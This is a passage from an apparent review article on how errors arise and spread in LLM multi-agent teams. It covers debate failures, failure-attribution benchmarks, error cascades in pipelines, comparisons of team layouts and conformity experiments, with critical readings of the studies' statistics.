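At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning failures were equally common in successful and unsuccessful debates, and Pitre and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in whether agents recover from their mistakes.

However, the two columns come from different labelling procedures. The model that labelled the successful debates was not told how they had ended, while the procedure for the failed debates took failure as given and searched for its causes. Pitre and colleagues therefore advise interpreting only large gaps between the columns.

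Another of their experiments casts doubt on even a large gap. They took 304 debates, in pairs that had the same question but opposite outcomes, and had a model label them without knowing the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates, whereas the original gap was 20% against 71%. Some of the difference may come from slightly different definitions and from matching the questions, which removes differences in difficulty, but knowing the outcome probably explains part of the original gap.

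Pitre and colleagues found the most errors in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. The agents may have misled one another, but Hao and colleagues found that agents change many answers even with no peers present, and Pitre and colleagues did not run a control without peers.

In a comparison of team designs on the same questions, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Missing information, which would also handicap a single agent, seems to have mattered more than team size.

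### Finding which agent erred, and when

A developer who wants to repair a team needs to know where a run went wrong as well as what kind of failure occurred. Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and the step responsible. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard definition, in which the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

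i* = min { i : Z(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }

Here τ̃ᵢ is the run as it would have gone if step i had been corrected, and Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another agent made the decisive error at step 16, when it overlooked a film in the table, *Demon Slayer*. The error became visible at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

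The usual test of how well a method can identify the agent and step behind a failure is Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each marked with its decisive error. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the runs came from two agent systems using GPT-4o. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the original results as 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a guess at the wrong step can still point to the right agent.

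The best later result comes from DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues. DeFA first maps which steps used the output of earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it spread, and uses a language model to choose the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, it identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time.

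They ran rival methods on the same model, GLM-5.2. The model found the right step in 17.9% of runs when given the whole trace at once, and in 31.5% when it searched by repeatedly halving the trace. The strongest rival method reached 43.5%. The two simpler methods date from the original study, so better models alone have brought some progress, but following an error through the trace has brought considerably more.

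Some failures do not spread in this way because the agents are stuck in a loop. Liao and colleagues' method searches for such loops separately, and it beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 and 4.40 points on the two parts of Who&When.

These scores measure agreement with expert judgement, since the annotators of Who&When did not rerun each trace with the supposed error corrected. DeFA and the method of Liao and colleagues also rely on judgement, asking a model what a correction would have done. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that judging traces by reading them yields only correlations. To show that something in the history caused a failure, a researcher should restore the exact state of the run, change only that part of the history and let the same agent continue. The researcher should also repeat the unchanged run, because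 an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, comes closer to this standard. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. On 300 of these, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. The model found it 69.7% of the time when given just the whole trace, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. Planted errors may be much easier to spot than natural ones, so the higher scores don't mean attribution is nearly solved.

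Blaming the earliest correctable step can also give odd results. In Heng's example of two agents that overran a shared budget, reducing either agent's claim would have prevented the failure, so the blame falls on whichever agent went first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes a definition that depends more on each agent's duties. A verifier should not be blamed for missing an error in something it wasn't asked to check, even if it could have caught the error.

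The same work treats step accuracy of 14.2% as too low for verdicts. DeFA's accuracy of 52.7% is far better, but it still picks the wrong step in nearly half of the runs. A developer can use such a tool to decide where to start reading a trace, but should confirm the diagnosis before redesigning the team.

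## How an error grows as it passes from agent to agent

An error in a team's final report may have entered many steps earlier and changed form on the way. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example from a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent records Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. An analyst, who sees only the researcher's notes, calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. A writer turns this into prose and blames supply-chain disruptions for the rise. A reviewer, who sees only the report, finds its reasoning sound and approves it.

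By then the report contains a false figure, a false growth rate and an explanation for something that may not have happened. Anyone with the accounts could have checked the researcher's note by looking up one number, but a reader checking the final report has to work out which number the explanation depends on and where it came from. The report is internally consistent, which is all the reviewer can check.

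Doubts get lost in the same way, as when the notes in the cargo-bike pipeline left out the footnote that marked a figure as provisional. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this confidence laundering (*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, 2026), because an uncertain choice looks settled to the next agent. For every model they tested, the receiving agent was less overconfident when a signal of uncertainty came with the answer.

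### What compounding does alone

If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, whether one agent takes the steps or several do. Dividing the steps among agents lowers that chance only if handoffs make errors more likely or harder to catch.

If a check after each step catches and corrects a share d of the errors, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls to 0.05 × (1 − d). With d at 90% throughout, all ten steps come out right 95.1% of the time. If d starts at 90% and falls by ten percentage points at each step, so that the last check catches nothing, the chance that all ten come out right is 75.6%.

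An error that enters at the first of four stages has to get past three checks. Its chance of surviving is (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃), where each d is the share of errors that check catches. If each check catches 70% of errors, 2.7% survive. If the checks catch 70%, 50% and 10%, 13.5% survive. At these rates, a designer who can include only one check should put it at the first handover, where it lets through 30% of these errors, rather than the last, where it lets through 90%. The formula assumes that errors missed by one check are no harder than others for the next check to catch.

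### Planted errors in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar measured how error detection changes along a real pipeline. Their four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and answered 140 questions about company accounts. For each question, as soon as the researcher agent had finished its notes, software changed two or three of the figures in them, making 346 changes in total. It shifted amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

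In the first experiment, two detectors examined each agent's output. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the accounts, flagged claims that looked suspicious, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
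| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Neither detector found 82 of the 346 errors in the final text, and Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline had made them invisible. But a detector will also miss a false figure that the writer has left out. In their third experiment, which used a different model, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report when there were no checks. The drop in detection at the first handover is better evidence that the pipeline makes errors harder to detect. GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 11.6 points there in the first experiment, and few figures disappeared at that handover in the third.

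The second experiment tested whether better models would solve the problem. Four other models looked for the errors in the researcher's notes, where they are easiest to find. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the four, found 87.0%. The models had more trouble with dollar amounts than with percentages, because a cost of $71.2 billion is plausible for Boeing. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, but it applies only to a checker that can't see the accounts and has to judge whether a figure is plausible.

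The third experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, now running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report. When a program checked the numbers at the end, 58.4% still did. When the same program ran at all three handovers and passed corrections to the next agent, 16.2% got through, and the share of reports free of planted errors rose from 18.6% to 68.6%.

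Singh and Pawar infer that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. The comparison is unfair, though, because the final check could only detect errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better.

### From 24.6% to 89.3%

Singh and Pawar describe the process as a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A false figure begins as a raw fact, then becomes part of a calculation, a narrative and finally an approved conclusion. They estimate the chance that an error escapes at each boundary between these stages as the share of errors that the check there missed. This chance rises from 24.6% at the first boundary to 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the last. The product of the three is a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, compared with the measured rate of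 16.2%.

The rise is probably much smaller than reported. Singh and Pawar appear to have divided each check's catches by all 346 planted errors, including those no longer in the text. Only 24.6% of the errors, about 85, were still in the writer's report at the last check. It caught about 37 of these, so its escape rate was nearer 56%. The same correction gives escape rates of about 22% and 26% for the first two boundaries. The last handover itself also hid little, since detection barely changed there in the first experiment.

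Multiplying the rates is also a mistake, because the checks tended to miss the same errors. The first check missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only five of these. If the checks had been independent, about 37 errors would have got past all three. In fact 80 did, though some later dropped out of the report unnoticed. Repeating one kind of check adds little if it always misses the same errors.

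### Chains in which errors shrink

Other researchers have found that errors shrink along a chain. For *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims and scored it from 0 to 1 by comparing the claims with reference facts and asking a model to judge them. A higher score means more hallucination, or unsupported content.

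Their main measure is the amplification factor, the last agent's score divided by the first agent's, so a factor below one means that errors shrank. It averaged 0.84 in chains of two and 0.64 in chains of three, where the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims became correct or less wrong, while 7.3% became worse. Agents deleted another 11.4%, so some of the improvement came from answers containing fewer claims. In 3.8% of cases, agents corrupted or removed something true.

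Jamshidi and colleagues also propose an equation for longer chains:

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + μH(p) + noise

Here hᵢ is agent i's score, α is the share of the previous agent's score that carries over, H(p) is the uncertainty in the prompt, and μ is the weight given to it. If α is between −1 and 1, the average score settles at μH(p)/(1 − α). An ambiguous prompt would then keep producing errors no matter how many agents revised the answer. The paper leaves estimating α to future work, so this is still a hypothesis.

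Another explanation for the measured fall is the order of the models. GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama 3 70B always went third, so the results mix the effect of position with the difference between the models. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 or 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, so reading the other answers probably helped. But a single model that revised its own answer also improved, to 0.371, so part of the gain doesn't require a second agent.

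*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) counted how often agents repaired wrong answers and how often they harmed right ones. A planner answered a multiple-choice question, an executor answered after seeing the planner's choice, and a critic then reviewed the result. For all three models tested, both the executor and the critic made repairs more often than they did harm. Claude Sonnet 4 did best as an executor, with a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25%. As a critic, it had a repair rate of 3.0% and a harm rate of 1.9%.

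Barrak traces most of the remaining failures to the planner, partly because the scoring rule assigns the failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong. The executor and the critic might have missed the same question working alone.

### Why the findings conflict

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that fact-checkers had been unable to confirm or refute and passed each through a chain of five small models. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next but received nothing to verify the claim with. When all five agents ran on the same model, the share of added, unsupported detail in the text rose from 21% after the first agent to 31% after the fifth. With five different models, it rose from 6% to 59%. More than half of that increase came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, so much of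 it may be due to that one model.

| Experiment | What later agents could see | What happened to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Only the previous agent's output | Fewer remained in the text, but they became harder to detect |
| Cao and Dou | Only the previous agent's output | Unsupported detail grew |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The original prompt and all earlier answers | Hallucination shrank, with a small loss of accuracy |
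| Barrak | The original question and earlier answers | Repairs outnumbered harms |

The experiments differ in their models, tasks and measures, but the table suggests that what happened to an error depended on what later agents could see. Errors shrank when those agents could see the original question, and grew or became harder to find when they could see only the previous agent's work.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to pipelines in which every stage used the same model. They kept the stages, instructions and output limits fixed, and changed only whether later stages could see the original problem. In the most extreme case, a four-stage pipeline running on Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages couldn't see the original and 55.5% when they could. A single call to the model solved 79.5%. In a control on another set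 of problems, Bu and colleagues gave later stages the original problem with almost every word replaced by blanks. This brought no improvement, so the extra length alone did not explain the benefit.

This is strong evidence that a handover can cause failures, because the missing information was the only difference. It is weaker evidence about how false claims spread, because a later stage may fail for lack of a fact it needs, even if it received no false information.

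### When an error spreads through a graph

Agents that write back to one another can pass an error around in loops, which the models above don't cover. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a team as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads the first one's messages. They follow a single false claim and write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i relies on it in round t:

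sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

The first part covers agents that already hold the claim, where δ is the chance that an agent gives it up. The second covers agents that don't yet hold it. aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise, and β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from reading one agent that holds it. The product is the chance that every such exposure fails, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one succeeds.

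At the start, when few agents hold the claim, the equation is roughly linear, and the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ and ρ(A) is its spectral radius. This number describes how strongly the network multiplies a signal that keeps circulating through it. If five agents all read one another, each message reaches four others and ρ(A) is 4. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to such a group, they found β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The left side is then 1.48, far above 0.025.

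The criterion is useless for a pipeline that runs in only one direction. Such a pipeline has no loops, so its spectral radius is 0 and the criterion never predicts growth. Yet an error can still pass from each agent to the next and ruin the final report. In a test with five agents in a line, the planted item reached 92% of them. The full equation still fitted this case well.

The planted item in these fitting tests was a meaningless codeword, so the tests measured whether agents copied it, not whether they believed it. In six existing team systems, Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted it. Agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so this result is better evidence of how far a trusted error can spread than of how often ordinary mistakes spread.

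### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the team's layout unchanged. Software intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it, along with the evidence, so that the sender can rewrite them. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the software either forwards it with a warning or looks for outside evidence, depending on the setting. It also records where each claim came from and what it depends on, so that a developer can trace an error to its source.

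In tests with planted false claims, the fastest setting kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, averaged over three team systems and three ways of presenting the claim. In one combination of system and presentation, the fastest setting succeeded in only 58.3% of runs. Asking agents to review their own messages worked in 32% of runs.

Sending claims back was essential to the defence. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but turned off the blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no defence.

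Cao and Dou attached a record to each claim, with its source, evidence, history and whether anything supported it. Unsupported detail after the fifth agent fell from 31% to 2% when the agents used identical models, and from 59% to 3% when they used different ones. But the system neither verifies claims nor blocks them. More than 95% of the unsupported claims reached the end with their meaning intact, so the record helps only if someone reads it. The agents also had to return the claim in a fixed format, which may have encouraged them to copy it rather than rewrite it. Cao and Dou did not test the effect of the format separately.

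### What checks at each handover cost and miss

Thorough checking takes more tokens and time. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, each usable, error-free result took about 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds at the fastest setting, and 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds at the strictest. The success rate was only five percentage points higher at the strictest setting. The structured handovers that Barrak tested cost two to three times as much as a single model and were often eight to ten times slower. They raised accuracy by as much as 36 points on programming questions, but by less than four on a test of logic.

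The number-matching program in Singh and Pawar's pipeline added only about 0.9 seconds in total. It was fast because it already had the reference values, which a company writing a new report may not have. It ignored differences of less than 2%, and Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%. Xie and colleagues likewise verified claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves. Without a trustworthy source, a checker has to judge claims by how plausible they sound.

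Catching an error doesn't always repair the report. In 87 of the 266 cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't use the correct one, leaving a gap. Reports from the checked pipeline scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, against 4.16 with no checks and 4.44 with only a final check. Differences of about 0.3 may be noise, since the final check changed nothing in the reports, yet they scored 0.28 higher than those with no checks. Singh and Pawar, however, regard the checked pipeline's lower score as a real drawback.

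A precaution that uses less compute is to show an agent the original task again. In tests by Bu and colleagues, this raised the amount of text the pipelines read by a median of 17%. The effect on accuracy depends on which stage sees the task. In one pipeline running on Gemma 3 12B, the second handover was the one that lost information. Showing the problem to the stage after that handover raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing it to the stage before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Better instructions can also prevent some of the loss. In another pipeline, the first agent had to list the quantities in each problem. When Bu and colleagues told it to include every stated relationship between the quantities, the accuracy lost by hiding the problem from later stages fell from 36.5 points to 7.

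## How the layout of a team contains or spreads errors

Most experiments on error cascades use one layout, so they don't show whether another layout would have stopped the same mistake. The broadest comparison of layouts is the scaling study by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT. They posted it in December 2025 with 180 configurations and later expanded it to 260. A configuration is one model running in one layout on one benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and even the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best current models.

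### Five layouts on six benchmarks

The five layouts were a single agent, independent agents, a centralised team with an orchestrator, a decentralised team whose agents debate, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers also write to each other. Teams usually had three workers. Every layout had the same tools and instructions.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
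| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57%, independent | +80.8%, centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35%, independent | +9.2%, decentralised |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11%, independent | +5.6%, decentralised |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19%, centralised | +2%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15%, independent | −2%, hybrid |
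| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0%, independent | −39.1%, hybrid |

The changes are percentages of the single agent's score. On financial analysis, for example, +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and none needs the others' results to begin. A single agent worked through the same sources one after another and covered less material.

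Agents can hardly divide up crafting in Minecraft, because each move depends on what the previous move left in the inventory. In the diorite-wall example, two of the three workers had nothing useful to do. Independent agents did worst because they couldn't pass on what they had done.

Web research was about as hard for single agents as financial analysis, but the best team gained only 9.2% on web research. So how well a task divides into parts is a better guide to whether a team will help than how hard the task is.

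Kim and colleagues say they matched compute by giving every layout the same maximum number of steps, but the match seems loose. The settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralised team's three workers 45 in total (five rounds of three steps for each worker). On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for comparing a single agent with a team when they use different amounts of compute. If the single agent does as well as the team on no more compute, that rules out a benefit from coordination. A team's win shows such a benefit only if the single agent had at least as much compute. By that rule, the teams' losses on PlanCraft are trustworthy, but some of their gain on financial analysis may come from extra compute.

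The correction can be large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies for comparisons that tested a team against both a single answer from one model and a stronger baseline, in which the model answered several times. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of these comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the stronger baseline.

### Where the figure of 17.2 comes from

In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures do not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, though people often quote them that way.

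The paper itself defines two measures. The task-level measure is a ratio of failure rates:

A = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on an analysis of the tokens in each trace. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are trace-level figures. The task-level ratios below follow from the average success rates:

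| Layout | Mean success | Ratio of failure rates | Trace-level amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Compared with a single agent, independent agents failed 18% more often (0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18), and the other teams failed about as often. Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range for this measure, about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages seem to cover only the study's original four benchmarks, since the single agent's scores on those four average exactly 46.6%.

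A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible here. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and a team can't fail more than 100% of the time, so the team's failure rate can't exceed 1 / 0.534, or 1.87, times the single agent's. A ratio of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time.

It is unclear what the trace-level figure measures. It is meant to capture the work that coordination failures cause, yet independent agents, which exchange no messages and had no coordination failures, scored by far the highest. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the figure's main effect on success was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). In the version with 180 configurations, errors had seemed to do more damage on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007), but that effect was no longer significant when they added two benchmarks (p = 0.332).

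Independent agents still performed poorly, but this was because that layout joins the workers' outputs without a vote. One worker's mistake stayed in the answer even if the other two had got it right. The result therefore provides little evidence about independent agents that vote.

An orchestrator seemed to catch some kinds of error. Centralised teams omitted needed context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent teams. But adding more communication channels brought new problems. Hybrid teams had the most channels and also the most misread messages, conflicting assignments and mismatched records.

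### Does a team stop helping at 45%?

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. If this holds, a developer could test one agent to decide whether to build a team.

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to predict success from features such as the model's capability and the number of tools. Two of its terms matter here. The number of agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and the product of the number of agents and the single agent's success rate has a coefficient of −0.236. Adding agents stops helping when the two effects cancel:

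0.040 − 0.236 × P* = 0, so P* ≈ 0.17

P* is on a standardised scale, where 0.17 corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much lower or higher. The second has a p-value of 0.004, but the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark are not independent. Allowing for this raises the p-value to 0.105. Correcting instead for testing 19 effects at once raises it from 0.004 to 0.084.

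Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, because another term, the single agent's success rate, passes both checks. That term has a positive coefficient (0.250), which means that systems, unsurprisingly, do better on tasks that a single agent already does well. The coefficient doesn't show that extra agents help less on those tasks.

The rule did better in a direct test with eight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a debating team. But each case had only 20 tasks, and five of the 15 correct predictions each depended on a single task.

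Choosing the best of four teams also makes the rule easier to confirm below 45%, since one of four noisy scores will often beat the single agent's by luck. Above 45% it makes the rule harder to confirm, but the single agent still beat all four teams in six of seven cases. This is the best evidence for the rule, though luck can contribute here too, because any team will look worse next to a single agent that happens to do well on 20 tasks.

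The full regression has 20 parameters and explains 37.3% of the variation in success on configurations not used to fit it. A version with only capability, number of tools and number of agents explains 36.0%, so the measures of coordination add very little. When Kim and colleagues applied the formula to three newer models, including GPT-5.2, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid layout would be best for all three.

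In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran a preregistered test of the 45% rule in simulated customer service. They compared a single agent with a centralised team in about 7,950 conversations, using six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi limited how many tokens the whole team could write, based on how many the single agent used.

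The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed validity checks, and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower. In the two combinations where the rule predicts a team should help, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Even with no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

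However, the team was badly handicapped. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi report the flaw and built a fix, but did not rerun the experiment with it. They also couldn't tell whether the team's disadvantage grew with the single agent's ability, which is the central claim behind the rule. Their results are a good reason not to expect a team to help merely because a single agent scores below 45%, but they don't show whether a better team would have helped.

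### What a checking hub can promise

The argument for a central checker has a simple mathematical form. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers n agents that each handle a different part of a job. Each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and one surviving error spoils the result. With no checking, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one error occurs can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Dividing by p, the chance that one agent fails at its own part, gives an amplification of at most n.

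If a hub receives every output and removes a share d of the errors, the probability that a given agent makes an error that survives is p(1 − d). The same steps then give an amplification of at most n(1 − d).

If three agents each write part of a software release with a 10% chance of error, the release fails 27.1% of the time without a reviewer, which is 2.71 times the error rate of a single agent. A reviewer that removes half the errors cuts the failure rate to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43.

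Banu cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with this result, but warns against treating them as values of its amplification factor. Both exceed the factor's upper bound, which is 3 for three workers.

The bound also doesn't show that dividing the job caused the extra failures, because it compares a team that does three parts with an agent that does one. One agent that did all the parts at the same error rate would fail just as often, as with the ten-step job in the previous section. The reviewer improves the odds, and a developer could add one to a single agent's work too.

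The formula also assumes that the hub makes no mistakes of its own. If the reviewer in the example independently spoils 10% of releases, the failure rate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95³, or 22.8%, and most of the benefit is lost. If the reviewer spoils about 15%, the team would do just as well without one.

A hub that relays messages without checking them can spread errors through a team. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, a false claim quickly reached nearly all the agents in teams that communicated through a hub, but spread more slowly in decentralised teams. The hub exchanges messages with every worker, so a claim it accepts can reach any of them with a single message.

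### One faulty agent, or one lost message

A more direct way to compare layouts is to make one agent faulty and measure how much worse the team performs. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, either by rewriting an agent's instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 points in flat teams (where agents communicate as equals), and 23.7 points in pipelines.

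In experiments on lost and damaged messages, however, flat teams did much better than sequential or hierarchical ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, using software that dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents. Under these faults, flat teams still succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical teams.

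Hierarchy ranked first in one study and last in the other. The different meanings of "hierarchical" explain this better than the difference between faulty messages and faulty agents. In the 2024 study, the agent at the top saw several answers to the same subtask, so it could notice when one of them was odd. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, flat teams did better because evidence had a second route to the agent that needed it.

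The effect of a team's layout depended on which message was lost. When the lost message was a request for action or an observation from a tool, success rates differed by less than 0.7 percentage points between layouts. When it carried evidence to the agent that would check the work or make the decision, the success rate of flat teams was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others.

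*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms. Agents that do the same subtask give the team spare copies of the answer, but if each agent does a different subtask there are no spares, and a single uncorrected error can ruin the whole result, however many agents there are. An orchestrator with three workers could be either kind of team, depending on how it divides the work, and a diagram of who writes to whom would look the same in both cases.

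The position of a weak member also matters. Kim and colleagues mixed models of different quality in teams that did web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than centralised teams that used only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams, in which the agents debated and then voted, scored 2.0 points higher than decentralised teams that used only the stronger model. These averages come from only seven centralised and six decentralised mixed teams, and a weak member can't explain all of the centralised teams' loss, because one of the worst of them combined two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

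In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, switching to a flat layout rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. When part of a message's content went missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of a problem, because the message still looked complete to the agent reading it. Letting agents recover the evidence by another route helped in such cases, but only if the fault had not affected that route too.

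## Why agents give up correct answers when their peers disagree

Reading peers' messages can lead an agent to drop a correct answer, even when every message arrives intact. But an agent has to change its answer sometimes if it is to learn from its peers, so a high rate of changed answers doesn't by itself show that agents defer too much.

### The flip experiment

In the standard experiment, a model answers a question alone, reads the answers of several peers, and then answers the question again. Researchers usually write the peers' answers themselves so they can control how many peers agree and whether they are right. They count changed answers, or flips, separately for questions the model first got right and questions it first got wrong. Resistance is how often the model keeps a correct answer when its peers give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it replaces a wrong answer when its peers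 give the correct one.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced an early benchmark of this kind, called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions and five protocols:

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six peers give the right answer before the model replies.
- **Wrong Guidance:** six peers give the same wrong answer before the model replies.
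- **Trust:** the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the last one.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the last one.

Weng and colleagues reported that the largest model in each of five series lost, on average, 23.5% of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. They call all three figures conformity rates, but under Doubt the peers' final answer is correct, so a model that loses its correct answer there is moving away from its peers rather than conforming.

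A longer history had a modest effect. Under Trust, Llama3-70B lost 33.9% of its correct answers after one earlier round and 44.4% after five. The size of the majority mattered more. Under Doubt, the same model's losses fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when three peers agreed instead of six. But a single dissenter didn't always help. Qwen2-72B's losses under Trust rose from about 30% to 39.9% when five peers agreed instead of six.

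BenchForm has no control condition in which the model answers twice without peers, so it can't distinguish conformity from the self-revision that Hao and colleagues measured.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

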